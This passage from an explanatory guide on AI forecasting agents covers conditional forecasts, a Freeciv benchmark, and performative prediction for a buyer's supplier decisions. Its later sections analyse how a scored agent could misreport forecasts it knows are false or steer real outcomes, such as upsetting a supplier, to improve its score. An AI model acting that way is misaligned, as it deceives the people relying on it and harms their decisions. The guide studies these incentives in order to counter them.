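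Karger and colleagues make the same point about mask mandates. A forecaster who is sure that mandates save lives may still predict more deaths if there is a mandate, because governments impose mandates when many people are dying. Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. FutureSearch makes a similar distinction in *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, where it tells customers to use one tool for conditions they only observe and another for choices they control. The second tool compares the alternatives under explicit assumptions about the intervention. Asking about the effect of an intervention is an improvement, but no outcome will show whether the answer was right.

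An agent can also approximate the causal answer by forecasting separately for each combination of possible common causes, as the table does for one cause. Ten yes-or-no causes make 1,024 combinations. No person would make that many forecasts, but an AI system could. The answer will still be misleading if the list of causes omits the one that matters, so the list is the first thing to audit.

When the stakes are low, the buyer can do better by choosing at random which suppliers get an inspector. Their condition then can't influence the choice, so the conditional forecast and the causal one become the same, and over many suppliers she can score the forecasts for both options. Random choice also removes an incentive to misreport. If she always follows the agent's advice, it can report any number for the option it advises against, because she will never test it. Srinivasan and colleagues note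 that when markets are used to choose between actions, every action needs some chance of being selected.

### How AI systems handle conditions

AI systems seem to do worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. People at the Forecasting Research Institute say the models they tested in about late 2025 did significantly worse on conditional questions, as if they had partly misunderstood what a condition was. They expect gradual improvement, but in late 2026 they still thought AI was worse at these questions than the top superforecasters. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) found a similar weakness in a simpler setting, where models answered questions about given probability distributions and consistently did worse when the distributions were conditional. The parity with superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how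 well an agent will answer a question like "what if we send an inspector?"

The institute has since built a test in which it can observe both branches. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations build cities, research technologies and fight. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts, for example, whether one civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The researchers can also copy the saved game, change one thing and continue both versions.

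They made two such changes, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. For each of nine models, they compared its original forecast with the one it made when told of the change, and scored both against what happened in the changed game. On average, every model's forecasts were closer to the outcome when it was told of the change. The gains were small, from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

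In a control test, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition with no content, and its Brier score hardly changed, from 0.169 to 0.165. With the real condition about the republic, the score worsened to 0.360. They take this as evidence that the model responds to the content of a condition and not just to the word "if". That seems right, but the worse score also suggests that the model responded badly, which is hard to reconcile with the gains in the main test. They describe these tests as demonstrations and have not yet released the part for ordinary conditional questions, which would measure how often events occur together across many simulated games.

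The game also gives quick results on long-range forecasting. The nine models' average Brier score was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. These scores won't transfer to settings such as a supplier's board decisions, because the models are all from 2025 and the game has fixed rules and computer opponents. The ranking of models may transfer somewhat, since it correlates moderately (0.43) with their ranking on ForecastBench's real questions.

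Lee and colleagues propose replaying each position many times with different random events. A thousand replays would show how often an event given a 30% chance happens, to within three percentage points. This would check a single forecast, which nobody can do for the forecast about the buyer's supplier.

### When the buyer acts on the forecast

On 15 February the agent put the chance of a shortfall at 55%. Suppose the buyer had reacted by moving 3,000 of the units due in March to the standby supplier. Under the question's fine print, units that her firm cancels are excluded from both counts. The first supplier would then owe 7,000 units, and if the ledger recorded 6,500 of them (93%) as accepted, the question would resolve no.

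The agent would get a Brier score of 0.55² ≈ 0.30, but it might have been right about the original order, since the supplier may have coped only because it had less to make. The question still resolves, but on a different event from the one the agent forecast.

She can avoid this by asking for two forecasts before she decides:

> If all 10,000 units stay on order with this supplier until 31 March 2027, will the ledger on 10 April 2027 show fewer than 90% of them as accepted?

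> If the buyer moves 3,000 of the March units to another supplier by 19 February 2027, and no others, will the ledger show fewer than 90% of the remaining 7,000 as accepted on 10 April 2027?

The controller annuls the question whose condition fails. The remaining forecast is about what the buyer did, so its score is fair. The other forecast and the difference between the two stay in the log without a score.

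If she moves orders whenever the first forecast is high, she annuls the high forecasts and scores only the low ones. The low ones may be well calibrated, but she doesn't learn whether to believe the agent when it predicts trouble, which is when she most needs to know. She can still check the date and reason for each decision, and score events that she had no time to affect. For example, the question about January's deliveries was nearly settled before the February forecast arrived.

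### When the forecast influences the outcome

So far the agent has had no reason to care what the buyer does with its forecast. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast can't affect the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956 but most later work does not.

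Suppose a high forecast makes the buyer cut back her orders, and the supplier then gives its better customers priority over her. The chance of a shortfall rises with the reported forecast q, and is 0.2 + 0.5q. Only one report is then still true after the agent has made it, namely 40%, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Researchers call this a fixed point. Its expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. But for any report q the expected score works out at

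0.2 + 0.1q,

which is lowest at q = 0. The agent scores best by reporting that a shortfall is impossible, though it knows that after such a report the chance would be 20%. It has made the outcome more predictable, and the improvement in its score outweighs the penalty for the false report.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when forecasts can influence outcomes, the report with the best expected score generally doesn't match the forecaster's beliefs. For yes-or-no questions, if the influence is limited, there are scoring rules under which the best report comes as close as one likes to a fixed point. The Brier score isn't one of them, as the example shows. With more than two possible outcomes, no scoring rule can do this. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also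 finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter forecasters from manipulating events, and constructs a simple class of rules that does deter them in his model.

Sometimes no forecast would stay accurate once reported, because the buyer acts on it. Suppose she pays for extra shifts at the supplier whenever the forecast chance of a shortfall is above 20%, and the extra shifts cut that chance from 30% to 10%. If the agent reports 30%, she pays for the shifts and the chance falls to 10%, but if it reports 10%, she does nothing and the chance stays at 30%. She can again solve this by asking for two forecasts, one with the extra shifts and one without.

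How much this matters depends on how developers train the agent. Training on old questions gives it no reason to steer anyone, because its answers can't change the past. The incentive appears when a developer trains it on live questions whose outcomes its own forecasts helped to decide. The incentive is stronger if the agent can also act, such as by sending emails or placing orders. An agent that forecast a shortfall could then cause one by upsetting the supplier. The buyer should give the forecasting agent no such powers, and if another agent from the same provider has them, she should keep a record of everything that agent sends.

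She can also measure the influence directly. For each question she gets a forecast, then tosses a coin to decide whether to read it immediately or leave it sealed until after the outcome. She doesn't tell the agent which she chose. If shortfalls are more common when she reads the forecasts, reading them is probably part of the cause. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 350 forecasts in each group, and she would have to make half of her decisions without reading the forecast.
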